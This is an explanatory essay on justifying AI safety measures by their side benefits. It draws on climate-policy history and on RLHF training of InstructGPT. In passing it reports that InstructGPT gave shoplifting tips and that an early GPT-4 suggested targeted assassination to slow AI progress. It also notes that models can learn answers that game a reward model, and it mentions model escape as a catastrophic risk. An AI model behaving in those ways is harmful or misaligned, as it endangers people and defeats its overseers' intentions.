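# Justifying AI safety measures by their other benefits: security, reliability and efficiency

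## What no-regrets and co-benefit arguments claim

Some measures that make artificial intelligence (AI) safer also bring gains that have little to do with preventing a disaster, such as better security, more reliable products or lower costs. Supporters can argue that these gains alone make such a measure worth taking, even if the disaster was never going to happen. This is called a no-regrets argument, a term that comes from climate policy.

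There are two defences of a government office that tests new AI models and tracks what they can do, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. One is that its staff might discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The other, which Whittlestone points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025), is that the same monitoring helps a government with an innovation agenda to spot technology trends and applications early. Either reason could lead a minister to fund the office, but probably not in quite the same form, because someone who wants to hear about trends has less reason to pay for expensive weapons tests.

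The first defence concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with AI's help or AI systems that people could no longer control. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*), sets the threshold for such a risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only certain incidents qualify, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control.

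Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only about five to eight are large enough for that law's heavier duties, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

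### The terms

A co-benefit is a gain from a safety measure other than the reduction of catastrophic risk. The glossary in *AR6 WGIII Annex I* (2022), from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, defines the term more generally as a positive effect that a policy aimed at one objective has on another. For example, Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026) recommends air filtration and sterilising lamps against engineered pandemics, which advances in AI could bring closer, and mentions protection against the common cold "as a bonus".

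A no-regrets measure is one whose co-benefits cover its cost. The Hot or Cool Institute, a think tank, lists "no-regret" among the older labels that "co-benefits" has replaced in climate policy, but the two ideas differ, since a co-benefit can be real and still far too small to cover a measure's cost. The 2001 glossary of the IPCC's *Working Group III* uses the term more strictly, for cuts in greenhouse gases whose other benefits, such as cheaper energy and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society, not counting the benefits of avoided climate change. In AI, a developer that secures its model weights has taken a no-regrets measure if the trade secrets this protects are worth at least as much as the security costs.

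The no-regrets test turns that description into a rule that a safety measure should be adopted only if its benefits at least equal its cost, without counting the catastrophic risk it reduces. A finance ministry applies the test if it funds the model-testing office only when better software purchasing saves the office's whole budget. Let *C* be the cost of a measure, *B* its co-benefits and *R* the value of the reduction in catastrophic risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the measure when *B* + *R* is greater than *C*. The no-regrets test requires *B* alone to be at least *C*, however large *R* is. Someone can praise a measure as no-regrets without accepting the test.

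Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make a system safer. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money, so if a company holds back a finished model for two months of extra safety training, the delay is part of the tax. When a safety technique also improves the product, the tax is negative. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* counts as a tax any alignment investment that hurts a company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. On that definition, a measure that earns customers' trust over five years may still be a tax.

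Private benefit is the part of a measure's benefit that goes to whoever pays for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes travel agencies whose chatbots give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. If the company that built the underlying model pays to train it not to give this advice, the agencies avoid embarrassment, but the company's private benefit is only what it gets back in fees.

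Additionality is the safety a measure adds beyond what people would have achieved anyway for other reasons. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the legislature's findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, though some reported too little or inconsistently. The law's additionality is therefore the improvement in reporting and compliance, which is much less than the full value of the frameworks.

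### Four claims that sound alike

"It pays for itself" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The weakest claim is that the measure imposes little burden. This is not enough to make it a no-regrets measure, which must also have co-benefits. To support the claim, a developer would have to count all the staff time, computing power, delay and lost performance involved, ideally by comparing the same model with and without the measure. A measure that places little burden on developers may still cost others money. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and government testing of models before release, and expect these to place "only negligible burdens on AI companies". Taxpayers would bear the cost instead. Winter and Bullock think the expense is justified because the arrival of transformative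 AI may matter so much that almost any improvement in the odds is worth paying for. That may well be right, but it justifies the measures by the high stakes rather than by their other benefits.

A second claim is that the measure is profitable for the developer. The evidence would be higher sales or lower costs than the developer would have had without it. A company's conduct is also evidence, because a company that believes the claim should adopt the measure unprompted and keep it when a rival drops it.

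Tsoy's model shows why the answer can depend on the company. A single provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then bargain over the access fee, add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and this cost falls with the amount of safety data *n* as *b*/*n*^β, where *b* and β are positive constants, so each extra batch of data saves less than the last. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower costs gains at its rivals' expense. The provider may spend too little, because it does not receive the full value its safety training creates.

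So the claim could be true for the travel agency but not for the frontier developer. However, Tsoy derives this from a simplified model of a market and considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

The *International AI Safety Report (2025)* noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It drew instead on other industries, where firms in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects tend to underinvest in safety. But the same passage notes that a risky release can damage a company's reputation and its users' trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* cited business polling and research indicating that safety and risk had become a leading bottleneck to AI adoption. If customers are holding back for that reason, safer products should sell better, though the obstacles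 businesses name are only a rough guide to what they would pay to remove them.

The third claim is that the measure's benefits exceed its cost for society but not for the developer. This is close to the IPCC's 2001 definition, which refers to "costs to society". Showing this requires estimating both the gains to everyone, including people who never bought the product, and the developer's share of those gains. Safety research is a plausible example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work (2025)* describes it as having high upfront costs and, where the research is basic, substantial spillovers, so that one company pays and its competitors benefit too.

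The second and third claims imply opposite policies. If a measure benefits the developer more than it costs, a government can mostly leave the decision to the company, or at most publicise the evidence. If the benefits exceed the cost only for society as a whole, someone has to provide a rule, a subsidy or a way to share the cost. The insurance paper suggests sharing it through compulsory insurance with a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies own together. This would in effect make them fund safety research jointly.

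Advocates also make the social claim for whole countries. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that safety and security are conditions for lasting innovation in emerging economies because they build trust and attract investment. Their evidence comes from other technologies. Robust security helped the Kenyan payment service M-PESA win users, and Costa Rica lost around 2.4% of its annual GDP to a ransomware attack in 2022. These cases make the claim believable, but neither quantifies the return on an AI safety measure.

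The final claim is that people who disagree about the risk can all support the measure. This claim is about politics, and it could hold even for an expensive measure if each side had its own reason to want it. The evidence would be opponents endorsing the same text, and then legislators passing it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt the catastrophic scenarios, set out three groups of "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops. The broadest group protects institutions such as the free press. Another builds knowledge and expertise, for example through research funding and transparency requirements. The third includes early warning systems and whistleblower protections. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that some policies do not qualify as "no regret". They think releasing powerful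 models openly would spread power and strengthen defences, but might also make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Later in 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps endorsed required transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, despite their very different expectations about AI. The evidence that such agreement leads to government action is weaker. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reported that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety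 researchers.

### Why advocates argue this way

One reason to argue from co-benefits is that nobody can settle the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that estimates of catastrophic AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, with no record of similar events and no precise model to constrain them, and they do not expect experts to converge. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* argues that insisting too much on evidence before acting can also make the evidence harder to gather. A measure with enough co-benefits avoids these problems because its supporters need not agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

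Competition is another motive, because a developer that accepts a large alignment tax may lose ground to one that does not. LessWrong credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses: finding companies and governments willing to accept the tax, or reducing it until developers will accept it without much persuasion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes an extreme version of the second response, a hypothetical technique that would remove the danger and improve performance so clearly that every competitor would have to adopt it, public-spirited or not.

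Politicians want results they can point to soon. Whittlestone describes how the political mood changed between Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and its successor in Paris in early 2025, which was renamed the AI Action Summit. There the US vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." One of Whittlestone's recommendations for such times is to take the level of political interest as given and look for proposals that reduce AI risks while serving goals governments already have. She insists that the proposals must "genuinely" serve those goals, and warns against introducing safety policy under false pretences.

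The main doubt about this approach is that companies and governments would take many self-financing measures anyway, while some of the measures that matter most against catastrophe may never pay for themselves. Someone who defends safety only by its co-benefits has no argument for those measures.

How much this matters depends on the measure. The same questions apply to energy efficiency in the 1990s and AI models in 2026: what the measure cost, who paid, who gained, and whether the gain was large enough to persuade the people paying. It also matters how much of the measure companies or governments adopted beyond what they would have done anyway, and what they left undone.

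## No-regrets policy on climate change since 1989

On 30 January 1989, ten days after George H. W. Bush became president, Secretary of State James Baker told the newly formed IPCC that governments could probably not afford to wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty about global warming. While research continued, he wanted countries to focus on "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change". *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, records his three examples: greater energy efficiency, reforestation and cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer and trap heat.

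Environmentalists generally welcomed the speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. Energy efficiency would also reduce American dependence on foreign oil and help the trade balance. But the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin of Sweden, warned at the same meeting that efficiency would not be enough. Fossil fuels supplied 80% to 85% of the world's energy, and forecasters expected industrialised countries to burn 15% more by 2000, whereas limiting warming would take "substantial reductions".

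### From a starting point to a limit

State Department officials were at first as impatient as Baker. "We simply cannot wait – the costs of inaction will be too high," they wrote in a briefing paper that February. *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler, 2015) presents this and other declassified memos, and describes how the administration retreated as business opposition grew. The US had reservations from the start, and its support for creating the IPCC came with the caveat that any response would have to take other social and economic goals into account (National Security Archive, 2026).

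Baker withdrew from the subject because of a potential conflict of interest and made no more speeches on it. According to Hecht and Tirpak, the main influences on American policy were the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, the chief economic adviser, Michael Boskin, and the budget director, Richard Darman. All three doubted that the evidence for warming justified the cost of cutting emissions. "No regrets" became one of the three principles of the US negotiating position, alongside counting all greenhouse gases together and keeping every commitment voluntary. Baker had proposed starting with measures that were justified by their other benefits, but the administration now treated those measures as all that it could promise.

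*U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker and Blodgett, 2009), a report for Congress, describes the policy's measures. The national plan of December 1992 relied mostly on voluntary schemes, led by the EPA's Green Lights programme for efficient lighting. It also listed efficient motors and computers, tree planting, better handling of livestock waste and a change in nylon manufacturing. One of the largest items was a regulation setting landfill standards, which was expected to prevent methane emissions equivalent to 39 million metric tons of carbon, out of the plan's expected total of 150 to 200 million.

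Almost none of this was new. The plan was a compendium of existing and expected activities and, in its own words, "does not seek to identify or recommend additional policies and measures". Many of the programmes came from the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which Congress had written mainly in response to Iraq's takeover of Kuwait. The plan therefore added little by the standard of additionality, however useful the programmes were.

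CFCs raised the same problem. In a November 1989 statement (archived by The American Presidency Project), the White House said CFCs made up about 25% of US greenhouse emissions and cited the president's commitment to phase them out by 2000. But governments had already agreed to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. When American negotiators proposed counting those cuts towards a climate agreement, the European Community objected, and the US eventually dropped the idea.

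The policy excluded any binding target or timetable. European governments wanted a treaty with both. Germany, for example, had committed to cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 25% to 30% from 1987 levels by 2005. The US refused, and the climate convention that 154 nations signed at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 set developed countries only the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

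American officials had no agreed estimate of what a target would cost. Boskin's council put the cost of switching to cleaner energy at between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. The National Academy of Sciences thought the country could cut or offset 10% to 40% of its 1990 emissions cheaply or at a net saving. The administration also had political reasons for refusing a target. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), it did not want to override the industries that opposed targets, and officials feared a deluge of environmental lawsuits if the country missed one.

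In April 1992, two months before the Rio summit, the administration published an analysis suggesting that existing programmes would bring emissions in 2000 to within 1.5% to 6% of stabilisation. Other governments assumed that the US could now accept the target. It still refused, because economic growth, population or fuel prices might push emissions up, and a binding promise would then force it to adopt measures with unknown costs. The refusal was consistent with the no-regrets test. A government that applies the test can promise measures that each pay for themselves, but not a level of emissions, because reaching that level may take measures that do not.

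### The energy-efficiency gap

The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* also called no-regrets measures "measures worth doing anyway" and included those that only broke even. *No Regrets Options*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2001 report, required net costs to be negative. Analysts should in principle count every cost and benefit except avoided climate damage, but the IPCC found that most studies had left out some of the external costs and the costs of implementing a policy. Some measures may have appeared to have no net cost only because of these omissions.

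The 1995 summary reported agreement that countries could improve energy efficiency by perhaps 10% to 30% beyond existing trends, over two to three decades, at no net cost or at a profit. This puzzled economists, because if insulating a house saves more money than it costs, the owner has a reason to do it without any government programme. They call the difference between the efficiency investments that seem profitable and those that people make the "energy-efficiency gap".

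The IPCC explained the dispute with a graph that has economic output on one axis and emission cuts on the other. A curve called the production frontier shows the most an economy can produce at each level of cuts. An economy on the curve can cut emissions further only by giving up output. No-regrets options exist only when an economy is below the curve, because it is then wasting resources and can have more of both output and emission cuts.

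Modellers using top-down models, which represent the whole economy, usually assumed that the economy was already efficient, so every cut in emissions had a cost. Those using bottom-up models, which add up the engineering costs of particular technologies, usually assumed that it was inefficient. Their estimates differed accordingly. For the rich countries of the OECD, most top-down studies estimated that the annual effect of holding emissions at 1990 levels would be between a gain of 0.5% of GDP (about $60 billion) and a loss of 2% (about $240 billion). Bottom-up studies found that developed countries could cut emissions by 20% within two to three decades at no cost or at a profit.

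There are two main explanations for the gap. The more popular one is that real barriers stop people from making good investments. They may not know how much insulation would save, or may be unable to borrow the money for it. A landlord has little reason to pay for a new boiler if the tenant pays the heating bill. If this explanation is right, a government can help by providing information or loans, or by setting efficiency standards. But the IPCC pointed out that a barrier justifies government action only if the government can remove it for less than the savings are worth.

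The other explanation is that the savings are smaller than engineers predict, and people who decline the investment are making a reasonable choice.

### The Michigan weatherization experiment

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested the second explanation on the largest home-efficiency scheme in the US. The federal Weatherization Assistance Program has improved more than 7 million low-income homes since 1976, at no charge to the households, with work such as insulating attics and walls, sealing leaks and replacing furnaces. An auditor first enters details of the house into a computer model, and the programme pays only for measures that the model predicts will save at least a dollar per dollar spent.

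The economists could not forbid eligible families to apply, so they randomly chose which households to encourage. They selected roughly a quarter of a sample of about 30,000 Michigan households. A canvassing company made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls to this group, and helped people with the paperwork. The other households could apply on their own.

Even so, only about 6% of the encouraged households had their homes weatherized, compared with less than 1% of the rest. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each additional home weatherized. Fowlie and colleagues compared the energy use of all households in the two groups and attributed the difference to the extra 5% or so of homes that the encouragement had brought into the programme. This method works only if the encouragement itself did not change how people used energy. To check this, they looked at encouraged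 households that were never weatherized and found no change in their energy use.

Weatherization cut energy use by about 20% in the homes that joined because of the campaign, a real saving for a poor family but far less than the model had predicted. The work cost an average of about $4,600 per home. The model's estimate of the lifetime savings was $9,810, while the economists' central estimate of the actual savings was $2,349, about half the cost.

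The two savings figures are not quite comparable because they seem to use different discount rates. The model discounted future savings at 3% a year, but the actual saving of $233 a year over the expected 16 years is worth about $2,349 only at a rate near 6%. In energy terms, the model predicted that the homes would save 56 million British thermal units a year, but they saved 17 million, so the model overstated the savings by a factor of slightly more than three.

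One possible reason is the rebound effect, in which people respond to cheaper heating by keeping their homes warmer. To test this, surveyors visited homes on cold days and measured the indoor temperature. Weatherized homes were about 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

If the households had paid for the work themselves, their return would have been -2.3% a year. The return to society was -7.8%, even after the economists counted the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases and local air pollution. It was lower because other customers have to cover part of what a household saves on its bill. Avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide cost about $200, while the US government then valued the damage from a ton at roughly $38.

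When an earlier version of the study appeared, newspapers reported that home efficiency does not pay. Green Building Advisor described weatherization experts who thought the headline writers should have looked more closely. The experiment covered only one programme in one state, during a rush to spend federal stimulus money, and it did not count the benefit of a house being less draughty at the same temperature. Across the programme, about $1,000 of the average cost per home went on extra work, including rewiring and asbestos removal to make the job safe. Excluding that cost would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. The result is also weak evidence about efficient lighting or computers, which made up part of the 1992 plan.

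Still, private auditors widely use the same model, and Fowlie and colleagues cite a study in another setting that found gas savings of only 29% of the prediction. The low take-up suggests that the two explanations of the gap also overlap. Applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the house and social security cards for everyone living there, and could then wait more than a year. An economist might call this a barrier, but it is also a burden on the family that the engineering model left out.

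### Cleaner air and public support

The case for co-benefits is much stronger for air quality. A power station that burns less coal emits less carbon dioxide and less of the soot and sulphur that damage people's lungs. The IPCC (2007) judged that the co-benefits of cutting emissions could in some cases be comparable to the cost, though it warned that estimates varied widely. In *Co-benefits of mitigating global greenhouse gas emissions for future air quality and human health*, West and colleagues (2013) estimated that the avoided deaths were worth $50 to $380 for each ton of carbon dioxide cut, more than the marginal cost of the cuts in 2030 and 2050.

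These gains are local and come within years, so a country that cuts its emissions gets cleaner air whatever other countries do. That should have made a climate treaty easier to negotiate, but Hecht and Tirpak recall that the negotiators before Rio never seriously discussed the link between greenhouse gases and local air quality.

The clean-air argument for cutting carbon dioxide emissions has two limits. First, the public gets the cleaner air but the power station's owner pays for it, so a measure that is no-regrets for society still loses the company money. Second, a government that cares only about clean air can fit filters to the chimneys without reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

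Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed people in 24 countries. Those who expected climate action to bring other benefits, such as economic development or a more caring community, were more willing to act, whether or not they thought climate change was important. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, gave people different justifications for climate policy and found that this made little difference to their support.

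The findings are compatible, because a survey can show that belief in co-benefits and willingness to act go together without showing that one causes the other. People who already favour a policy may be more likely to believe good things about it. Bernauer and McGrath's experiments more closely resemble campaigning, and they give less reason to expect that a new slogan will change minds. Neither study measured what happens when people receive the benefit, such as a lower bill or a city with less smog.

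Legislators responded to other benefits to a limited extent. Congress passed major energy laws in 1992, 2005 and 2007 that promoted efficiency or cleaner energy, but Parker and Blodgett note that the managers of the 2005 law preferred to avoid debating the climate at all. That law also encouraged the use of coal. The Senate rejected mandatory limits on greenhouse gases by 55 votes to 43 in 2003 and by 60 to 38 in 2005. A coalition built on energy security would vote for measures that improved it, but not for much of what climate policy needed.

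### Emissions after Rio and the fall in solar prices

The Bush administration forecast that US greenhouse emissions would rise by 1.4% to 6% between 1990 and 2000 under its plan, and by 13% without it. Emissions rose by 14.3%, more than the forecast without the plan.

The programmes may still have saved energy, since the economy grew faster than forecasters had assumed. Under Bill Clinton, low emissions forecasts appear to have contributed more to the shortfall than smaller-than-planned cuts did. His administration's 1993 plan, which was also mostly voluntary, promised to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2000 with cuts equivalent to 109 million metric tons of carbon. By 1997 officials had lowered the expected cuts to 76 million tons, partly because Congress had not fully funded the programmes, and had raised their forecast of emissions without the plan by 157 million tons.

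More than four-fifths of the shortfall came from growth. Even if every programme had delivered everything the administration first promised, emissions would have been about 155 million tons above the target, because cheap measures were limited and emissions kept growing.

The target was modest, since greenhouse gases would still have built up in the atmosphere if emissions had stayed at their 1990 level. Failure to meet it led governments to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set mandatory limits for developed countries. The US signed but never ratified it, and George W. Bush's administration abandoned it in 2001. Bush instead proposed cutting emissions per unit of economic output by 18% by 2012. Three-quarters of that cut was expected anyway, so the policy would add about 4.5 percentage points.

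The IPCC had never treated no-regrets measures as sufficient. In 1995 it listed reasons for going beyond them, including the risk of net damage from climate change and the case for precaution. It also gave a good argument for taking them first: they would save money to help pay for costlier measures and allow time to learn about the risk and develop new technology. That argument depends on governments later taking the costlier measures. Later advocates put more weight on the damage itself. The Stern Review of 2006 estimated that unchecked warming would cost the world at least 5% of its GDP every year, and the Hot or Cool Institute credits it with helping to change the view of climate policy as purely a cost.

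Cheaper solar power then lowered the cost of cutting emissions. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a Second Thoughts essay from around 2023, puts the 1975 price of solar panels at about 400 times the price when it was written, by which time solar power was cheaper than coal. Cleaner air and energy security could hardly have justified solar power for a national grid at the 1975 price, but a utility with no interest in the climate might choose it at the later price to save money.

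The essay credits progress on climate change to a patchwork of subsidies, research grants, rebates and efficiency standards, along with entrepreneurs and activists who kept working when success looked unlikely. Some of that spending would have failed a no-regrets test at the time. A finance ministry that applied the test strictly in 1975 would have bought almost no solar panels for its power grid, leaving manufacturers with fewer customers while they learned to make panels cheaply.

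## Training models to follow instructions and answer reliably

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example in AI safety of a measure adopted for its other benefits. It adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about the long-term risks of AI did much of the early work on it, and the leading developers then adopted it because it made their products better.

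Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of documents. This teaches the model a great deal but doesn't make it helpful. For example, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more writing exercises, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. This was a sensible prediction, because a web page that contains one such exercise may well contain others, but it was no use to anyone who wanted the story.

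### How human-feedback training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a set of models trained with human feedback to follow instructions. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project and hoped the method would also help with far more capable future systems.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

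Judging an answer is usually quicker than writing one, so the next step relied on rankings. The contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and put them in order. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. With rankings for 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a separate "reward model", which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single score. If answers A and B have the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

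1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores therefore mean a 50% chance that the person prefers A. A one-point lead for A raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the contractors. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this loop 256,000 times on about 31,000 prompts. This kept costs down because nobody had to read the answers. But the reward model only approximates what people like, so the language model may learn to give answers that score well but that people would hate.

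OpenAI guarded against this with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had imitated the contractors. The language model was trying to maximise

*r* − β log(*p*_new / *p*_old),

where *p*_old is the probability that the imitating model would give the answer, *p*_new is the probability after further training, and β was 0.02. An answer that had become 1,000 times more likely lost about 0.14 points. The contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty at all, and also to models trained with a penalty 100 times larger.

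### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers added examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt.

This was good news for a company selling access to a model, since a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters needs far less computing power for each answer. The extra training also took little computing power. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second. The imitation step took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, so together they added less than 2%. These figures exclude the contractors' pay and the experimental runs,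 but Ouyang and colleagues report that the whole project cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. They concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

The "alignment tax" they described was a loss of performance on standard academic tests. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

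| Test | GPT-3 | After human-feedback training | With ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI kept training the model on some of the ordinary text that GPT-3 had learned from, to preserve its older skills. This recovered most of the loss but roughly doubled the training time. The remedy was less effective when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP without such examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model after human-feedback training scored 13.1, and the model trained with the remedy scored only 15.2.

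The tax was therefore positive or negative depending on the measure. Customers who wanted emails and summaries got a better product from a smaller model, but those who wanted translations from French got a slightly worse one.

The safety gains were uneven. In tasks limited to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for offensive language. It was also no less biased. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave tips.

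InstructGPT gave the tips because OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. The early commercial success of human-feedback training is therefore good evidence that customers will pay for a model that does what they ask, but much weaker evidence that they will pay for one that refuses harmful requests.

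Developers have since changed most parts of this process. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an overview of work that serves both safety and performance, lists several newer methods. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback replaces much of the human ranking. Process supervision rates each step of a solution as well as the final answer, and researchers have tried it mostly on mathematics. These changes make feedback cheaper or more detailed, but the developer still has to decide which behaviour to reward.

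### Windfalls, negative taxes and clean energy

Some advocates make a general argument about "alignment windfalls", which they define as investments that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to raise its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. Their standard example is human-feedback training. Nathan Labenz tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, and found it "totally amoral". It once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to the public, so it had a commercial reason to pay for the training that removed such answers.

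Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, divides a task such as a literature review into small steps that a person can check, instead of asking one large model for the finished review. Its customers stake their reputations on the results, so the company expects to earn more by making the work easy to inspect. Elicit has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is sound for customers who need to know where an answer came from.

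Public research could add to safety by finding and publishing windfalls, even if companies then adopt them purely for profit. Advocates argue that a company can choose only among the options it knows about. Start-ups tend to look only a month or two ahead, and a company that finds a profitable technique has reason to keep it secret. This is a fair answer to the worry that companies would adopt windfalls without outside help, though it justifies funding only the search for them, not their adoption.

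Proponents of a "negative alignment tax" make a stronger claim, that safety techniques can make the model itself more capable. They point out that the released GPT-4 was more useful and better behaved than the text predictor it was built from. Critics reply that this comparison combines two kinds of training: teaching a model to answer questions, which makes it more useful but also more dangerous in the wrong hands, and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it safer but slightly less useful to some users. A company can profit from the combination even if the refusals alone lose it money, in which case a less scrupulous rival could train its model only to answer questions.

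The word "tax" is also ambiguous. It can mean the average effect of today's safety work on today's products, and in this sense the tax may well be negative, meaning that the work makes the products better. It can also mean how much harder it is to build a very powerful AI system that is safe than one that is not. That difference could remain large even if every safety technique now in use improved products, and it matters more if several companies are racing to build such a system.

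Other supporters compare alignment to clean energy. They argue that the fall in solar costs shows early spending can make an unprofitable technology competitive, so governments should fund neglected alignment research now. This is a reasonable argument for subsidy. But a solar panel that replaces coal power cuts emissions even if its owner only wants a lower bill, while an AI model that pleases its customers is not necessarily less likely to cause a catastrophe.

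### Faster progress as a side effect

Human-feedback training may have brought dangerous AI closer if it made AI products much better, because better products attract the revenue and investment that pay for more capable models. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) responds to this objection. Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, partly to get a basic method running so that researchers could study where it fails.

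He replied that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought that withholding it would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, making progress slower at first and more sudden later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

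A commenter found the first reply hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022. The commenter thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of additional AI investment, and estimated that it had brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to the conversational format, the ease of access and the public's surprise at how good language models had already become. He thought training a model to imitate good dialogues would have had a similar effect.

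They disagreed less about the numbers. Christiano could accept $10 billion once the critic explained that total AI investment, broadly defined, was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year. He estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence of what happens to a product without RLHF. The critic called Sydney "economically unviable" because it had behaved so badly, but the comparison relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

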